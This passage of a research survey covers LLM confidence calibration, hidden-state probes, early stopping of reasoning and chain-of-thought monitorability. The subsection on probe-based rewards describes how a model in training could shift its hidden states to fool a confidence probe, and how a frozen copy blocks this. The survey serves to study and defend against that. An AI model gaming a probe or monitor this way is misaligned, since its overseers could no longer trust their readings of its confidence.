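Most of these methods act on a short answer or a confidence score beside it, whereas performed hesitancy is mainly a problem of reasoning text. RLCR comes closer because its models write an analysis of their uncertainty between the answer and the confidence score. Leaving out this analysis raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other questions. Some of that increase may come from using a format the model had not practiced, but the result is still evidence that deliberation after an answer has settled can improve the model's estimate of whether the answer is right. Counting changed answers would not detect such a benefit, because the answer is fixed before the analysis begins.

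However, the reward matters more than the analysis. When the model trained only for correct answers wrote the same kind of analysis, its HotpotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Writing text that expresses doubt does little for calibration unless the model has learned to derive an accurate confidence score from it.

*RL-ARC* (2026) applies calibration training to the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as the confidence it gives with its answer. Training the final number alone can make the two disagree. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* with ConfTuner, which trains only the last confidence score. About 22% of responses also gave a number during the reasoning. In 28% of those, the final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points after ConfTuner training, compared with 0.5% before.

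Xi and colleagues avoid the conflict by editing both numbers. They train a linear probe to predict whether an answer is right from the hidden state between the chain of thought and the answer. Then they replace every confidence number in the model's responses with the probe's estimate and fine-tune an earlier version of the same model on the edited text. In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's estimate was 66, so they replaced 85 with 66 in both places. They used a language model to remove examples whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside a 35.

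On three unfamiliar sets of factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and the AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Training on the same responses without new numbers left the error at 0.522. The trained model's confidence also stayed close to the probe's on individual answers. On the quarter of answers where the original number and the probe disagreed most, it was within 0.16 of the probe's on average, compared with 0.59 for a version trained on the original numbers.

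But Xi and colleagues left the reasoning steps and hedges as they were. A chain containing "wait" six times would keep all six if its tone fitted the new number, so the method aligns the numbers in the reasoning text much more than the style. The probe also mainly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. It separated right from wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of only 0.65, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, such as Jupiter to Saturn.

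The probe also fails to detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. When the model chose the same wrong option regardless of how the researchers ordered the choices, the probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67. A model trained on the probe's estimates will learn the same error.

### When a probe's reading becomes the reward

Xi and colleagues calculate their labels before training begins, so the model can't gain anything by changing what the probe reads. Reinforcement learning removes that protection if the reward depends on readings from the model in training. Suppose the reward is

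$$R = -(d - r)^2$$

where $d$ is the decisiveness of the text and $r$ is the probe's reading of internal confidence. A model that writes "perhaps" with a decisiveness of 0.50 and a reading of 0.94 loses 0.19. It can avoid the loss by writing more firmly, which is the purpose of the training. It can also shift its hidden states until the probe reads 0.50, while it still favors Jupiter as strongly as before. The reward is the same in both cases, but in the second the needless hedge remains and the probe no longer measures confidence.

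Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, block this route by computing the reward from a frozen copy of the original model, whose weights training can't alter. They trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims. The frozen copy processes the text that the trained model wrote, and probes on the copy's hidden states estimate whether the retraction or correction is a good one. The probes were trained to imitate the verdicts of a larger language model and cost about 90 times less to run for each correction.

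The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. The rest came from the corrections, each the best of 32 candidates as scored by probes, and from the effect of placing those corrections in the text. The probe scores would not necessarily reflect whether a correction was readable or on topic, so Prasad and colleagues multiplied them by separate ratings for both. Otherwise, a model might earn a high reward for text that scores well on the probes but is useless to a reader.

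A frozen copy would be less protective if the aim were to match wording to confidence, because its hidden states still depend on the text the trained model writes. If the trained model fills its reasoning with "wait" and "I'm not sure", the copy's hidden states may come to resemble those of a doubtful model. The probe would then measure low confidence, matching the doubtful text, and training would reward performed hesitancy. This failure is hypothetical, but Prasad and colleagues' experiment can't rule it out, since they rewarded corrections and not hedges. The copy can also become outdated, because its hidden states may not reflect confidence the trained model gains during training.

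One safeguard is to keep some measure of confidence out of the reward. For example, researchers could sample 20 answers to each test question and check whether the model's wording is more confident when more of those answers agree. If training brings the wording closer to the probe used in the reward but no closer to the level of agreement among the sampled answers, the model has probably learned only to match the probe. Sampling before and after training, as Eikema and colleagues did, would also show whether the model had changed its answers to fit its hedges.

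## Ending the deliberation once the answer is settled

A program that can tell when a model's answer has settled can stop the reasoning there, instead of correcting the doubt that follows. This method is called early exit. In the planet quiz, the model would stop before "Wait, perhaps it is Saturn", which would also make it cheaper to run. But early exit relies heavily on the second premise. If the answer was readable but not yet settled, stopping turns a provisional guess into the final answer.

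### Stopping when a probe is confident

Boppana and colleagues end DeepSeek-R1's reasoning early using the probe they trained to predict its answer letter. As R1 reasons, the probe uses the hidden states so far, which the model computes anyway, to give each option a probability. If the highest probability is below a chosen threshold, R1 writes another step. Otherwise the program stops R1 and takes the probe's top letter as the answer. Suppose the probe gives Jupiter 0.60, 0.92 and 0.96 after the three sentences in the quiz. A threshold of 0.90 stops the model just before "Wait", while a threshold of 0.95 stops it one sentence later, after it has written the doubt.

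On MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, and does not state the thresholds. If R1 normally answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, keeping 97% of its accuracy would mean 27 more wrong answers.

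The saving on GPQA-Diamond is compatible with R1's near-zero performativity rate there. If the probe and the text monitor both detect the answer halfway through the chain, the rate can be low even though the second half is unnecessary.

Taking the answer letter from the probe works only with a fixed list of options, and the model never explains the answer. Scalena and colleagues avoid both problems by having the model write its own answer. Their probe predicts which sentences in the chain of thought are "final-guess" steps, and after $k$ of these in a row, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking. With GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, $k=1$ cut token use by 39% and kept 89% of the accuracy, while $k=5$ cut it by 26% and kept 98%.

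The same probe, trained only on MATH-500 chains, saved 25% of the tokens on AIME and 35% on GPQA-Diamond. On the ZebraLogic puzzles it saved only 6%, yet accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Because the average saving was so small, most of the drop probably came from a minority of chains that stopped much too early. Across these three benchmarks, the probe signaled a final answer before the commitment boundary in 3% to 20% of GPT-OSS's chains.

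Scalena and colleagues report savings of up to 55% in their abstract and up to 35% in their conclusion. Gemma 4 reached 55% on MATH-500, but the probe signaled too early in 16% of its chains and missed the boundary altogether in 25%. The researchers warn that even a few premature exits may be unacceptable in medical or legal work.

### Reasoning that continues in the answer

Other early-exit methods need no probe. DEER makes the model give a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait", and exits if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. DynaSoR prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and exits once the answers agree. Both then insert the end-of-thinking marker. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested four models to see whether the marker ends the reasoning.

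Cutting a model's reasoning short often doesn't end its deliberation. With DEER and DynaSoR, two methods that stop reasoning early, QwQ-32B wrote a second end-of-thinking marker inside 34% and 23% of its answers, respectively. For a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1, the rates were 16% and 28%. They were below 3% for the other two models, and zero for all four when the models ended their reasoning themselves.

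The text before the second marker reads like the reasoning that the exit interrupted, so the deliberation had moved into the answer, where a user would read it. In the distilled R1's AIME answers with DEER, this text contained "Wait" a median of 22 times, compared with none after the marker. It also tended to be longer when the exit had removed more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67).

Ending the reasoning early can make the answer longer, which can cancel most of the saving. With DEER, QwQ's average reasoning length fell 44%, from 4,868 tokens to 2,707. But its answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%.

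Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted marker had too little influence on the tokens after it. They therefore added a constant to the score that determines the marker's attention weight:

$$\tilde{s}_{i,I} = s_{i,I} + \alpha$$

where $s_{i,I}$ is the score that answer token $i$ gives the marker at position $I$. With $\alpha = 4$, the marker's weight relative to any other token grows about 55-fold. In the distilled R1 with DEER, this reduced the share of answers with a second marker from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of the answers. Average accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. A much simpler remedy, putting a phrase that announces the answer before the marker, reduced the share to 0.1% with an accuracy of 74.6%. QwQ responded less to the stronger attention and lost about two points of accuracy.

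On the 99 MATH questions where the distilled R1 had resumed its reasoning after the forced stop, strengthening the marker lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, a drop that the averages don't show. Koh and colleagues conclude that DEER had often stopped too early and that the resumed reasoning partly made up for it. At least some of the "waits" in those answers were therefore useful.

Trial answers are also a poor signal for some tasks. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues ran DEER on Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia. Accuracy fell only from 42.5% to 39.8% on the 2025 AIME, but from 89.7% to 47.1% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. This may be because most tokens in a program are easy to predict, so a trial program can have a high average probability even if it contains a mistake.

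### Lower effort and requests for brevity

Users can also ask for less reasoning from the start. GPT-OSS has low, medium and high effort settings, which OpenAI trained into the model. Carlon and colleagues found that completed low- and medium-effort reasoning chains gave more accurate answers than high-effort chains cut off at the same length.

To find out why, they stopped every run at 512 tokens and grouped the questions by which runs had finished. Lower effort was ahead by 2.8 to 19.0 percentage points overall, depending on the model, exam and setting. Questions that only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to that lead. Questions that neither run had finished contributed −1.0 to 3.2 points, and no difference within that group was statistically clear. Lower effort was therefore ahead mainly because its runs finished earlier, not because they reached better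 answers within unfinished reasoning.

Lower-effort chains also contained fewer phrases that introduce an alternative strategy. But high-effort chains could be more accurate when allowed to finish, so some of the deliberation that lower settings omit is useful.

Asking Qwen3-14B to be concise and stay within a stated number of tokens shortened its reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length on GPQA-Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

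An instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer helped more. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy also rose by 2.7 points in cases where neither the prompted run nor the ordinary one had finished, so the instruction seems to have led the model to produce some answers earlier as well as end the text sooner. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was 1.0 point and no longer statistically clear.

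### Training a model to stop

*Settle* trains the model to write the end-of-thinking marker once its answer is stable. The researchers force answers at up to 40 points in each recorded chain. They label point $j$ "stop" if the answer there and every later answer match the last one:

$$y_j = \prod_{k=j}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a_{\text{last}}]$$

In one chain, Qwen3-4B reached the correct answer, 107, after 1,235 tokens, changed it to 106, and had returned to 107 for good by token 1,573. The first 107 is labeled "continue", and the points from token 1,573 onward are labeled "stop". Training raises the marker's probability at the "stop" points and lowers it at the "continue" points, while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

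On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B then used 40% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Its accuracy also fell by 2.6 points on AMC23, an American mathematics competition, and by 3.7 on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, but rose by 3.8 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. A consistently wrong answer also gets the label "stop", because the rest of the recorded chain would not have corrected it.

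The researchers compared points at the same length where the forced answer was correct, and tested whether the probability of ending the reasoning predicted which answers would stay correct. Before training, the AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance, and afterwards it was about 0.70. The untrained model's tendency to continue at these points therefore had almost nothing to do with whether its correct answer would last. This supports habit as an explanation for some of the surplus deliberation, at least in one small model on mathematics.

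Hosseini and colleagues shortened models' reasoning without rewarding brevity. They stopped chains of reasoning just before a "Wait", forced an answer and computed the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Then they trained the model to state that confidence as a percentage when prompted. Across four models, the chains became 10% to 19% shorter on average, with no significant change in accuracy. The chains did not get shorter when the percentages were shuffled among the training examples, so the effect depended on matching each percentage to its own reasoning.

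However, the trained models did not write these percentages in their ordinary reasoning. Their chains were shorter, but the shares of text spent on checking, exploring and calculating changed little.

### Whether a shorter chain is more truthful

Removing a false "I'm not sure" makes a text more truthful, but doesn't make the remaining text a better account of the model's decision. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested such accounts after three kinds of training for shorter reasoning. They had other language models predict the trained model's answer to a related question, with and without its chain of thought for the original question. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the chain provides:

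$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If the chain raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.30.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training. One method shortened Olmo 3 7B's chains by about 70% and cut the gain from 38% to about 21%. But another method shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter text isn't always less informative. Where the gain fell, it was mainly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently. After training, Olmo's chains still presented blood glucose as the main factor in diabetes predictions, although its answers no longer varied reliably with glucose.

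When a user's preference or a misleading hint had changed the models' answers, the models mostly still acknowledged it, except after their reasoning had been shortened very heavily. This is reassuring for people who monitor reasoning text, but it doesn't show whether the remaining expressions of doubt match the models' confidence.

Li and colleagues found that the text of a chain of thought tended to agree less with the model's hidden states where the chain of thought improved accuracy more. Removing text wherever the two disagree could therefore damage the reasoning that helps most.

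A developer can instead reward the chain for revealing the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample $n$ chains for each prompt and compare how probable an output is after its own chain with its average probability after all of them:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log P(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z_i$ the chain, $o_i$ the output and $|o_i|$ its length in tokens. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.5 on average, the reward is 0.59.

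The researchers first trained GPT-OSS 120B to write shorter chains. On GPQA-Diamond, a language model then rated the reasoning as less complete and legible, with the score falling from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the new reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. Disclosure and brevity are therefore partly compatible, although the original loss was small.

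This reward would do little to reduce performed hesitancy on easy questions. If the model answers "Jupiter" with the same probability after every chain, the reward for that answer is zero, whether or not the chain expresses doubt. The reward also depends on the whole chain, so it could be the same whether the model reveals "Jupiter" in the first line or the last. A reward for disclosing the current answer would have to compare the text with forced answers or probe readings at several points in the chain.

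### What a late correction is worth

Hosseini and colleagues measured what the model gains by continuing. For each point $t$ just before a "Wait", they compared the forced answer $a_t$ with the final one:

$$U_t = \mathbb{1}[a_{\text{final}}\text{ correct}] - \mathbb{1}[a_t\text{ correct}]$$

The value of further reasoning is 1 if it corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a correct answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. In 480 of Nemotron's chains on the 2024 AIME, the average value was highest when confidence was low and close to zero when confidence was high. Yet the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after first reaching a confidence of 0.95.

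Later reasoning can change answers even when its average gain in accuracy is near zero. If it corrects three wrong answers in a hundred chains and makes two correct ones wrong, the average gain is only 0.01. Stopping early would save a great deal of text and barely change the overall score, but three people would receive a wrong answer that the model would otherwise have corrected.

R1 made such a late correction on the Python question. Exiting at a 90% threshold would have kept the mistake and removed the text that exposed it. The model would then have given a wrong answer in firm wording that matched its internal confidence at that moment, so the answer would still have been faithfully calibrated.
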